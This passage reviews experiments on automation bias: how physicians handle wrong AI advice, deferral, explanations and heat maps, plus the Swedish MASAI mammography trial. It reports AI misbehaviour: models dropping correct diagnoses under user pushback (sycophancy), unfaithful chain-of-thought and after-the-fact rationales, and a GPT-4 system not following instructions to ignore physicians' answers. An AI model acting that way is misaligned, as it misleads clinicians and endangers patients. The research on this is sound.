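Physicians followed wrong computer advice long before language models existed. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. It also cites a 2003 study of electrocardiograms, in which correct advice made physicians more accurate, but occasional wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without help.

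*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a later mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the override formula to the results.

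| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | AI accuracy above which their overrides would do net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

Experience more than doubled the share of errors the radiologists corrected but hardly changed how often they departed from a correct suggestion. Even the very experienced group would have lowered the accuracy of any AI that was right more than 72 per cent of the time. This assumes they would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which is doubtful because people who see fewer errors may override less. BI-RADS also has several categories, so some departures from the correct one may have been too small to affect the patient.

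In a randomized study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent, according to *A human in the loop is not a control*, an essay on AI governance (Neely, 2026). Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 per cent said so.

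The AI was wrong on every case in the final block, and the physicians successfully overrode it more than half the time. Yet most of them did not report that it had got worse. They could evidently reject individual answers without concluding that the AI had failed. This is a problem for case-by-case delegation, because a physician who doesn't notice the decline will keep giving the AI the kind of case it used to get right.

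The physicians' accuracy at the start was 81 per cent. If that figure comes from the block in which the AI was right nine times in ten, as Neely's account implies, the physicians did worse than the AI would have done alone. In that case, they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

Neely acknowledges that the experiment tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

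### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran two trials with physicians who had already learned about the weaknesses of language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in what such models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six short written patient cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

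Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the group that received errors.

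If these scores average all six vignettes and the errors affected only the three that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among physicians who read the wrong advice.

The researchers conclude that the errors induced automation bias even in trained physicians. That is likely, but the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Physicians given correct recommendations had useful help on all six cases, while the others had it on only three. Part of the difference may come from lacking good advice rather than from believing bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training made the physicians better at spotting errors.

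In the second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to make physicians more selective with a nudge, a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, describes 72 AI-trained physicians who evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained clinically significant errors, this time for all the physicians. Half of the physicians also received two cues. One stated ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, so they would know roughly what to expect. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

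Physicians who received the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Because they received both cues together, the trial cannot show which one worked.

Qazi and colleagues present the nudge as a way to preserve clinical judgement. A physician who sees a red light and looks again is using her judgement, but one who simply avoids recommendations with a red light has moved her trust from one AI to three others. Both would score higher in this trial, but their results would differ when the light is wrong. That may happen more often outside the experiment, because the researchers planted these errors and other models had a fair chance of spotting them. When several models share a misconception because they learned from similar texts, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

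### When the AI withholds an answer

Another way to protect physicians from wrong advice is to hide it, as the deferral algorithms do when they send a case to the physician without the AI's opinion. Most evaluations assume that the physician then decides as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine American states: 191 physicians, 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and two others.

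The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. The clinicians decided separately on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the treatments for the three conditions. They first handled three cases without AI. For the next six, an AI scored how likely each condition was, and in three of these cases at least one score was potentially harmful. One group saw all the scores. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each potentially harmful score. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the message expressed no opinion about whether the patient had the condition.

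The figures below cover only decisions where the AI was wrong or withheld its score. A false positive is an unnecessary treatment, and a false negative is a needed treatment the clinician did not give.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Told that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |

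Clinicians made the right decision 62 per cent of the time without AI, but only half the time when they saw a wrong score, so the wrong scores led to about 12 more wrong decisions in every 100. In many of the cases where clinicians decided correctly despite a wrong score, they may not have noticed the error, because they would have reached the same decision without seeing the score. An experiment that doesn't measure how clinicians decide without AI therefore gives them too much credit for overriding its errors.

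Hiding the wrong scores brought unnecessary treatments back to the level seen without AI, but did not reduce missed ones. Out of every 100 treatments patients needed, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when they knew the AI had deferred. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may do more harm in respiratory failure than giving an unnecessary one. The difference in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62 versus 55 per cent) was not.

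Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why clinicians may miss conditions the AI doesn't score. Clinicians may take a missing score as a sign that the condition is absent, even though they had confirmed that a missing score doesn't mean this. Or the conditions the AI does score may come to mind more easily, so that clinicians overlook the others. If a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia and the AI scores only the heart failure, a clinician might prescribe the diuretic and forget the antibiotic. The second explanation would apply particularly to systems that divide the findings on one X-ray between the AI and the radiologist, as Sun and colleagues' does. It would apply less when the physician receives the whole case without any AI output. Deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in an earlier experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, in which people doing a wildlife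 conservation task saw either all of the AI's output or none.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But when the AI deferred instead, physicians regained only 2 of their 10 points, while the other group regained 13 of its 18. Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before regained all the accuracy they had lost, and their false negatives rose by only 2 points, compared with 13 for those who had not. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Familiarity may help clinicians understand what a deferral means, but age or training could also explain the experienced users' results.

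The design has two further weaknesses. All participants did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They deliberately hid some correct scores, about 11 per cent of the total, but a real deferral system would also fail to hide some wrong ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

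Cognitive forcing is a way of making people think before they accept an answer. A program can require the physician to commit to her own judgement before it shows its advice, or show the advice only if she asks. The idea comes from research on diagnostic errors, including a 2003 paper by Pat Croskerry on how physicians can minimise them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice and reported that it can reduce overreliance.

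An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 supports requiring physicians to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, assessed skin conditions with an AI. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred more to its errors. But physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

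By contrast, Neely reports that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve physicians' performance in the heart-sound study. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong and independent thinking should have helped most, physicians who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely gives no explanation and no margin of error. With only 48 physicians, the 13-point difference could be partly due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that deciding first is a dependable safeguard.

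The most detailed comparison of the two orders followed up a disappointing result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In that study, access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone did better than the physicians who used it. One suggested explanation was that physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) offers another explanation, that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

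Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed a GPT-4 system to work more like a colleague. It analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the physician's and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them residents, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis first. The others wrote answers using conventional resources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

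Physicians averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources alone, 82 per cent when they saw the AI second and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent, which is close to the median of 89.5. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the study was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 per cent higher than those who saw it second, and this difference was significant.

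Showing the AI's answer first appeared better in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which included no planted errors and used an AI that was better at these cases than the physicians were. Under those conditions, following the AI more closely raises the score, whether or not the physician has examined its reasoning. Unlike the skin experiment, which measured how far people deferred to the AI, this trial measured how well they did with a good one. An order of work that increases deference can therefore help or harm, depending on how accurate the AI is compared with the physician, which neither of them can know for a particular patient.

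When physicians saw good AI advice after giving their own answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. Nearly all the falls were by one point out of four, but they show that physicians sometimes gave up a better answer for a worse one. Physicians also caught a few errors that nobody had planted. One noticed that the AI had described a patient as feverish when his temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the AI acknowledged the mistake when she pointed it out.

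The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it seemed. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted the vignette and their own answers into the system together, and the system did not always follow its instructions to disregard those answers in its own analysis. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in 29 matched cases where the AI worked first. A physician who commits to a diagnosis and then sees the AI agree may take this as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own answer. To prevent this, the system can finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers, and still show it only after she has committed to them.

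Physicians who form their own judgement before seeing an AI's output may still change it for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents were asked why they revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, the reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

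The other form of cognitive forcing shows advice only on request. The Pakistani trials were similar in that consulting ChatGPT was optional, and wrong recommendations still lowered physicians' scores. The trials did not compare optional advice with advice shown automatically, so it is unclear whether having to ask made this effect smaller.

### From test cases to practice

The experiments differ in what they asked of physicians and what they compared them with.

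| Task | Participants | How often the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists of varied experience | 12 of the last 40 images | The same readers with correct suggestions |
| Heart sounds | 48 physicians, 38% still in training | 10% of cases, rising to 100% | Earlier blocks; deciding first or second |
| Vignettes, first Pakistani trial | 44 AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 cases, for half of them | Physicians with error-free advice |
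| Vignettes, nudge trial | 72 AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 cases | The same advice without the cues |
| Vignettes, American trial | 70 physicians | No planted errors; the AI scored 87% | Physicians' answers before seeing the AI |
| Respiratory failure | 259 clinicians, median 5 years in practice | At least one potentially harmful score in 3 of 6 cases | The clinicians' earlier cases without AI |

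Skill at the medical task seems to offer some protection against AI errors. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, and primary care physicians resisted wrong advice about skin conditions better than medical students did. But in the American trial, where the AI was mostly right and there were fewer errors to catch, years of experience made no significant difference to the scores.

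The error rates in these experiments are harder to relate to practice. A physician who finds a glaring mistake in the second of six vignettes has good reason to distrust the AI in the remaining four. If a hospital's AI is wrong in one case in 50, she may see correct answers for days before she meets an error, and by then she may have stopped checking for them. The experiments may therefore overstate how well physicians would catch errors at work. But planted errors are often chosen to be plausible, and some of a real AI's errors may be easier to spot.

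Vignettes also give the physician and the AI the same history, examination findings and test results, which removes her best reason for overriding it, that she has information it lacks. Everett and colleagues note that their cases assumed the patient had already been questioned and examined and the tests chosen. They add that language models may have an unintended advantage because their training texts often contain similar vignettes. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what a physician can add when she has time to talk to the patient, though they may be a fair test of a radiologist who works from the same film as the AI.

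A physician in practice may not have as much time to check an AI's advice as physicians had in the American trial. Those physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case in a session set aside for it, without interruptions or waiting patients, and they knew that researchers would score their answers. Jabbour and colleagues expected their survey to take about 20 minutes for nine cases, which is closer to the pace of a busy ward, but they point out that clinicians treating real patients may feel more pressure to be accurate. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is closer to practice. In that study, an AI made spoken suggestions during a simulated consultation while the physician was still gathering information, so the physician had to listen to the patient and judge the advice at the same time.

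A hospital can measure overrides among its own staff. Neely proposes adding known errors to the work that reviewers check, counting how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. A radiology department could put old films with confirmed diagnoses and false AI reports into the day's queue, and remove them before any report reached a patient. It would also have to include old films with correct AI reports, because otherwise a radiologist who rejected every report would get a perfect score. A hospital could not safely run the same test with insulin orders on a ward.

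## Experiments on whether the AI's reasons help physicians judge its advice

To override an AI selectively, a physician has to tell its good answers from its bad ones. She can try to do this by asking for its reasons, and Kempt and colleagues hold that she can't meaningfully disagree with a program unless it gives reasons she can understand. But experiments have found little sign that explanations help physicians reject wrong advice, and some explanations make a wrong answer more convincing.

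### What the physician can check

Van der Waa and colleagues distinguished three kinds of explanation: confidence, features and contrasts. Current systems can also cite evidence or write out a rationale. On the smoker's chest X-ray, the AI mistook an early tumour for a rib crossing a blood vessel. If the physician asks why the smoker needs no follow-up, the AI could give any of the answers in the table.

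| Kind of reason | Possible answer | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence estimate | 97 per cent sure that the film is clear | Whether answers with this score have usually been right |
| Features that weighed most | A heat map, coloured over the shadow | Whether the program used a relevant part of the film |
| Contrast | A rib and not a tumour, because its edge continues beyond the lung | Whether the edge does continue |
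| Cited evidence | A link to an earlier film or a guideline on follow-up | Whether the source supports the answer and applies to this man |
| Written rationale | A paragraph that may combine all of these | Each statement about the film, the man or the literature |

A confidence estimate describes the program's general reliability and gives her nothing to check on this film. The heat map would expose a crude shortcut if, for example, the colour lay over the hospital's label in the corner. Here the colour lies over the shadow, where it should be whether the shadow is a rib or a tumour. The contrast is more useful because it includes a claim that would be false if the shadow were a tumour. If she follows the edge and it stops inside the lung, she has found the mistake. A cited guideline may be genuine but not apply, perhaps because it covers people without symptoms and this man has a cough.

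Some systems combine these kinds of explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a program for telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The program names features that dermatologists look for and marks where it found them on the image, so a dermatologist can check whether they are there. The explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the program, but both could also rise if the program were wrong.

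### Heat maps and biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI. They randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each participant judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were in patients with acute respiratory failure. The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with the AI's ratings, and about half the participants also saw an explanation in the form of a heat map over the chest X-ray. In three of those six cases, the ratings came from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that one such model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.

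Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (calculated before rounding), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have reversed more than half the loss or slightly increased it, but they clearly did not restore the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

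Malcom and Smith report that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have alerted clinicians to the flaw. To spot it, a clinician had to notice the colour over the bones, remember that bones thin with age, and infer that the program was responding to the patient's age and not to an infection. The FDA had asked developers to make the logic of their models transparent so that clinicians could review it. In this experiment, clinicians could see part of the logic, but few seem to have recognised what was wrong with it.

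In another experiment, heat maps added little to the benefit of an AI's predictions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this experiment among the more reliable ones. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

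Explanations helped somewhat more in melanoma diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, but 20 got worse. The average gain does not show whether the explanations helped the dermatologists reject wrong predictions or accept right ones.

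### A rationale beside the diagnosis

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received one of three forms of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

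In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who received the AI's written reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures on overriding don't fully support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with the rationale adopted its diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time. With only a diagnosis, they did so 25.0 per cent of the time if the brief accompanying text was correct and 30.6 per cent if it was not. The rationale made them no better at rejecting wrong answers. They did follow correct answers more often, but they also received more of them, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per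 cent when it did not. In a comparison limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the rationale had no significant effect. However, the rationale still showed a benefit in a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the output.

Radiologists also don't seem to have examined the rationale very closely. They adopted a correct diagnosis 90.8 per cent of the time when the rationale was correct and 94.0 per cent when it contained errors. If they had checked each step, the errors should have made them hesitate.

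The list of five diagnoses worked worst. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists still chose that entry in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses not on it. A physician who asks for alternatives may have the same problem unless the answer includes the findings that would distinguish one diagnosis from another. However, GPT-4 with the rationale was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so a few unusual cases could have skewed the results for wrong advice.

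### Skin images, from laypeople to physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* experiment on skin conditions, reports how each kind of explanation affected people with different levels of expertise. The 623 laypeople decided whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

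Laypeople were right 69.7 per cent of the time without AI and 75.8 per cent with it. The table gives the change in percentage points when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

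Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, the written explanation still had the highest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. A company that tested only average accuracy would choose the explanation that misled people most. Laypeople trusted written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic ones more convincing.

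The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, chosen from hundreds of skin diseases. The AI assisting them was right about 79 per cent of the time. Without it, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5 per cent of cases, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. In Columbia DBMI's account, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

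That is plausible, but physicians who are right about one image in nine have little accuracy to lose. A wrong prediction can change a physician's answer without lowering her score if she would have misdiagnosed the image anyway. The comparison with laypeople, who started at almost 70 per cent on a different task, is therefore weak evidence about resistance to bad advice.

Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians and found more "deferential" participants among the students. They defined deferential participants as those who were right only when the AI was right. But someone with an unaided accuracy of 11.5 per cent has a 78 per cent chance of getting any two images wrong without seeing the AI's answers. The measure therefore partly counts lack of skill as deference. The same problem affects their finding that deferential physicians had performed worse without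 AI.

The written explanation raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis the least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. But it improved the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy from 0.08 without AI to 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could matter in practice because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

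Physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, and this effect was largest with written explanations, where the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points. Physicians normally ask for reasons after seeing the AI's answer, and a physician who has not yet formed a view may take one from a fluent reply.

### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

One of the images that misled laypeople showed an abnormal but benign mole. The AI classified it as melanoma, and the written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. That observation can be accurate and still support the wrong diagnosis, because benign abnormal moles can be asymmetrical too. A physician who checked only whether the mole was asymmetrical would have accepted the wrong diagnosis.

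The asymmetry mentioned in the explanation may also have played no part in the diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a separate language model, then wrote an explanation to fit it. If the classifier had relied on a ruler in the photograph, GPT-4V could still have written about asymmetry.

A language model that makes the diagnosis itself may have the same problem. Many models write intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that these steps are not always faithful, meaning that they do not always represent the process that led to the answer. Users often see only a summary of the steps, which a smaller model may have written, or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues accept that writing out steps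 can make answers more accurate, but they want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. They argue that text resembling human reasoning makes a system seem like something whose judgement deserves trust.

Their advice goes too far if the physician wants to check the diagnosis. If the AI reports that the smoker's shadow continues beyond the lung, she can look at the film, and what she finds is informative whether or not that feature influenced the AI. Faithfulness matters more when she is deciding whether to trust the program with the next patient. The biased models in the respiratory experiment relied on signs of age. If a language model had explained their ratings afterwards, it might have described shadows typical of pneumonia, and the clinician would not have had even the clue that the heat map gave her. Developers can look for such shortcuts by changing one feature at a time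 and recording whether the output changes, but a physician on duty cannot easily do this.

### When the physician pushes back

A physician can argue with a chatbot, but language models tend to shift their answers toward the user's views, which researchers call sycophancy. If she questions a correct diagnosis, the chatbot may change its answer to match her view instead of defending the diagnosis.

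In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave ten models 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe. They followed each answer with four objections of increasing force: mild confusion, a contrary claim, a personal counterexample and open scepticism about the AI. They instructed the models to be consistent. The table shows the percentage of answers each model kept.

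| Model | Diagnoses, after the first objection | Diagnoses, after all four | Research questions, after all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 94.2 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 91.9 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2 | 81.3 | 49.7 |
| o3-mini | 98.3 | 85.3 | 12.1 |
| o4-mini | 93.4 | 83.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 83.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 48.8 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 38.6 | 7.7 |
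| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |

The two Claude models abandoned more than half of their diagnoses in response to mild confusion, while the Gemini models kept nearly all of theirs. By the end, every model had changed at least half of its answers to the research questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that an open-ended diagnosis leaves more room to qualify and defend an answer than a choice between yes, no and maybe.

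On the research questions, GPT-5 gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong, abandoning 88.4 per cent of its correct answers and 68.4 per cent of its incorrect ones. It was right at first on 70.9 per cent of the questions, so about three-quarters of the answers it abandoned had been correct. Fewer than half of the answers it kept were correct. Whether GPT-5 kept or abandoned an answer was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. This may be partly because models tended to settle on "maybe", which is easy to maintain whether or not it is right. Of the ten models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to keep correct answers than incorrect ones.

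The exact rates depend on the method. Kim and colleagues used another language model, o4-mini, to write the objections and judge whether the answer had changed. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge part of the diagnostic set instead, they found fewer changes for every model. They ran the Claude models without extended thinking, a mode in which the models reason at length before answering, and newer models may behave differently. They also treated every change as sycophancy, although an objection can contain a good point.

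The instructions for writing the objections ruled out asking the model to explain itself, so the experiment did not test a neutral "why?". It applies most directly to a physician who reveals what she thinks, for example by asking, "Are you sure this isn't a tumour?" If the AI then agrees that it might be, she has learned little, because it might have agreed with the opposite suggestion too. When an AI admits a mistake, she can't tell from the admission whether it is justified, as it was over the supposed fever in the American trial, or merely compliant, so she needs to check the fact herself.

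A physician can reduce the risk that the AI will simply repeat her opinion by asking it which findings distinguish a rib from a tumour before she says which she suspects. Her department could also have the program save its first answer and reasons, so that any later change is visible. These precautions don't ensure that the answer is right, but they make it easier to tell whether the AI reached it independently.

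### Reasons only on request

The experiments by Jabbour, Spitzer, Xu and their colleagues showed explanations automatically. They therefore measure how an explanation affects a physician who receives one, but not how often she would want one or which answers she would question. The Dutch triage simulation let participants choose whether to ask for reasons, but it had only seven participants, too few to show how asking affects accuracy.

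If physicians ask for reasons mainly when they disagree with the AI, as those participants did, the reasons may do more to prevent wrong overrides than to reveal unnoticed errors. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the physician corrects 40 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 90 correct answers, which leaves 850 decisions right. If she asks for reasons before each of these 130 overrides and can always tell from them who is right, she drops the 90 mistaken overrides and keeps the 40 good ones, so 940 decisions are right. The other 60 errors remain because she agreed with the AI and did not ask.

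If the reasons always persuade her, whether or not they are sound, she drops all 130 overrides and ends up with the AI's 900 correct answers. That is still better than 850, but her final authority no longer contributes anything. An experiment on requests should therefore report how often the answer changed the physician's mind when she had been right, as well as when she had been wrong. It should also include a group that reviews the case again without seeing any reasons, since a second look may help by itself.

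### Making a reason checkable

A checkable reason points the physician to something she can examine without relying on the AI's description. For an image, the AI can name and outline a finding, as the melanoma program does. For a treatment, it can link to the relevant guideline passage and state which of the patient's details make it apply. The AI should also include a finding that would count against its answer, because features common to both diagnoses, such as the mole's asymmetry, cannot distinguish them.

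The check also has to be quick enough for a physician to do. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI-written summaries click through to verify the source. Physicians may be more careful, but they are unlikely to make much use of a link to a 60-page guideline when they are busy. Xu and colleagues propose giving clinicians a brief rationale in routine cases and more evidence, including conflicting features, when their initial diagnosis differs from the AI's. This would save reading time, but it wouldn't help catch errors that the clinician and the AI share.

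For the smoker's X-ray, the AI could help the physician judge its reading by outlining the shadow it reads as a rib and showing the same place on an earlier film. If the shadow was there three years ago and looks the same, the AI's reading becomes more plausible. If the earlier film shows no shadow, the physician has a reason to order a scan, even if the AI explains its reading fluently.

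## Clinical trials in which AI divides or checks the work

Experiments with test cases can show how physicians respond to an AI's errors, but not whether patients fare better in ordinary care. Researchers in Sweden, Kenya and Britain have run large studies of AI in ordinary care, and clinicians had a different kind of choice in each country. Swedish radiologists decided what every mammogram showed, but an AI score determined which mammograms got a second reader. Kenyan clinicians could ignore the AI's warnings. British general practitioners (GPs) could choose whether to use the AI at all.

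### One or two radiologists per mammogram

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one radiologist with AI support would be enough for most mammograms. According to HealthDay (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, and later excluded 19.

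The AI was Transpara, a commercial program. It marks suspicious areas on the images, gives the examination a raw score from 0 to 98 and converts this into a risk score from 1 to 10, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. About a tenth of examinations receive each risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that in MASAI, one radiologist read each examination with a risk score of 1 to 9 and two read each examination with a score of 10. This rule requires about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45 per cent fewer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the actual reduction in the trial at 44.2 per cent.

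The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* notes. The two groups therefore differed in two ways: with AI support, most women had one reader instead of two, and the readers had the AI's findings to consider.

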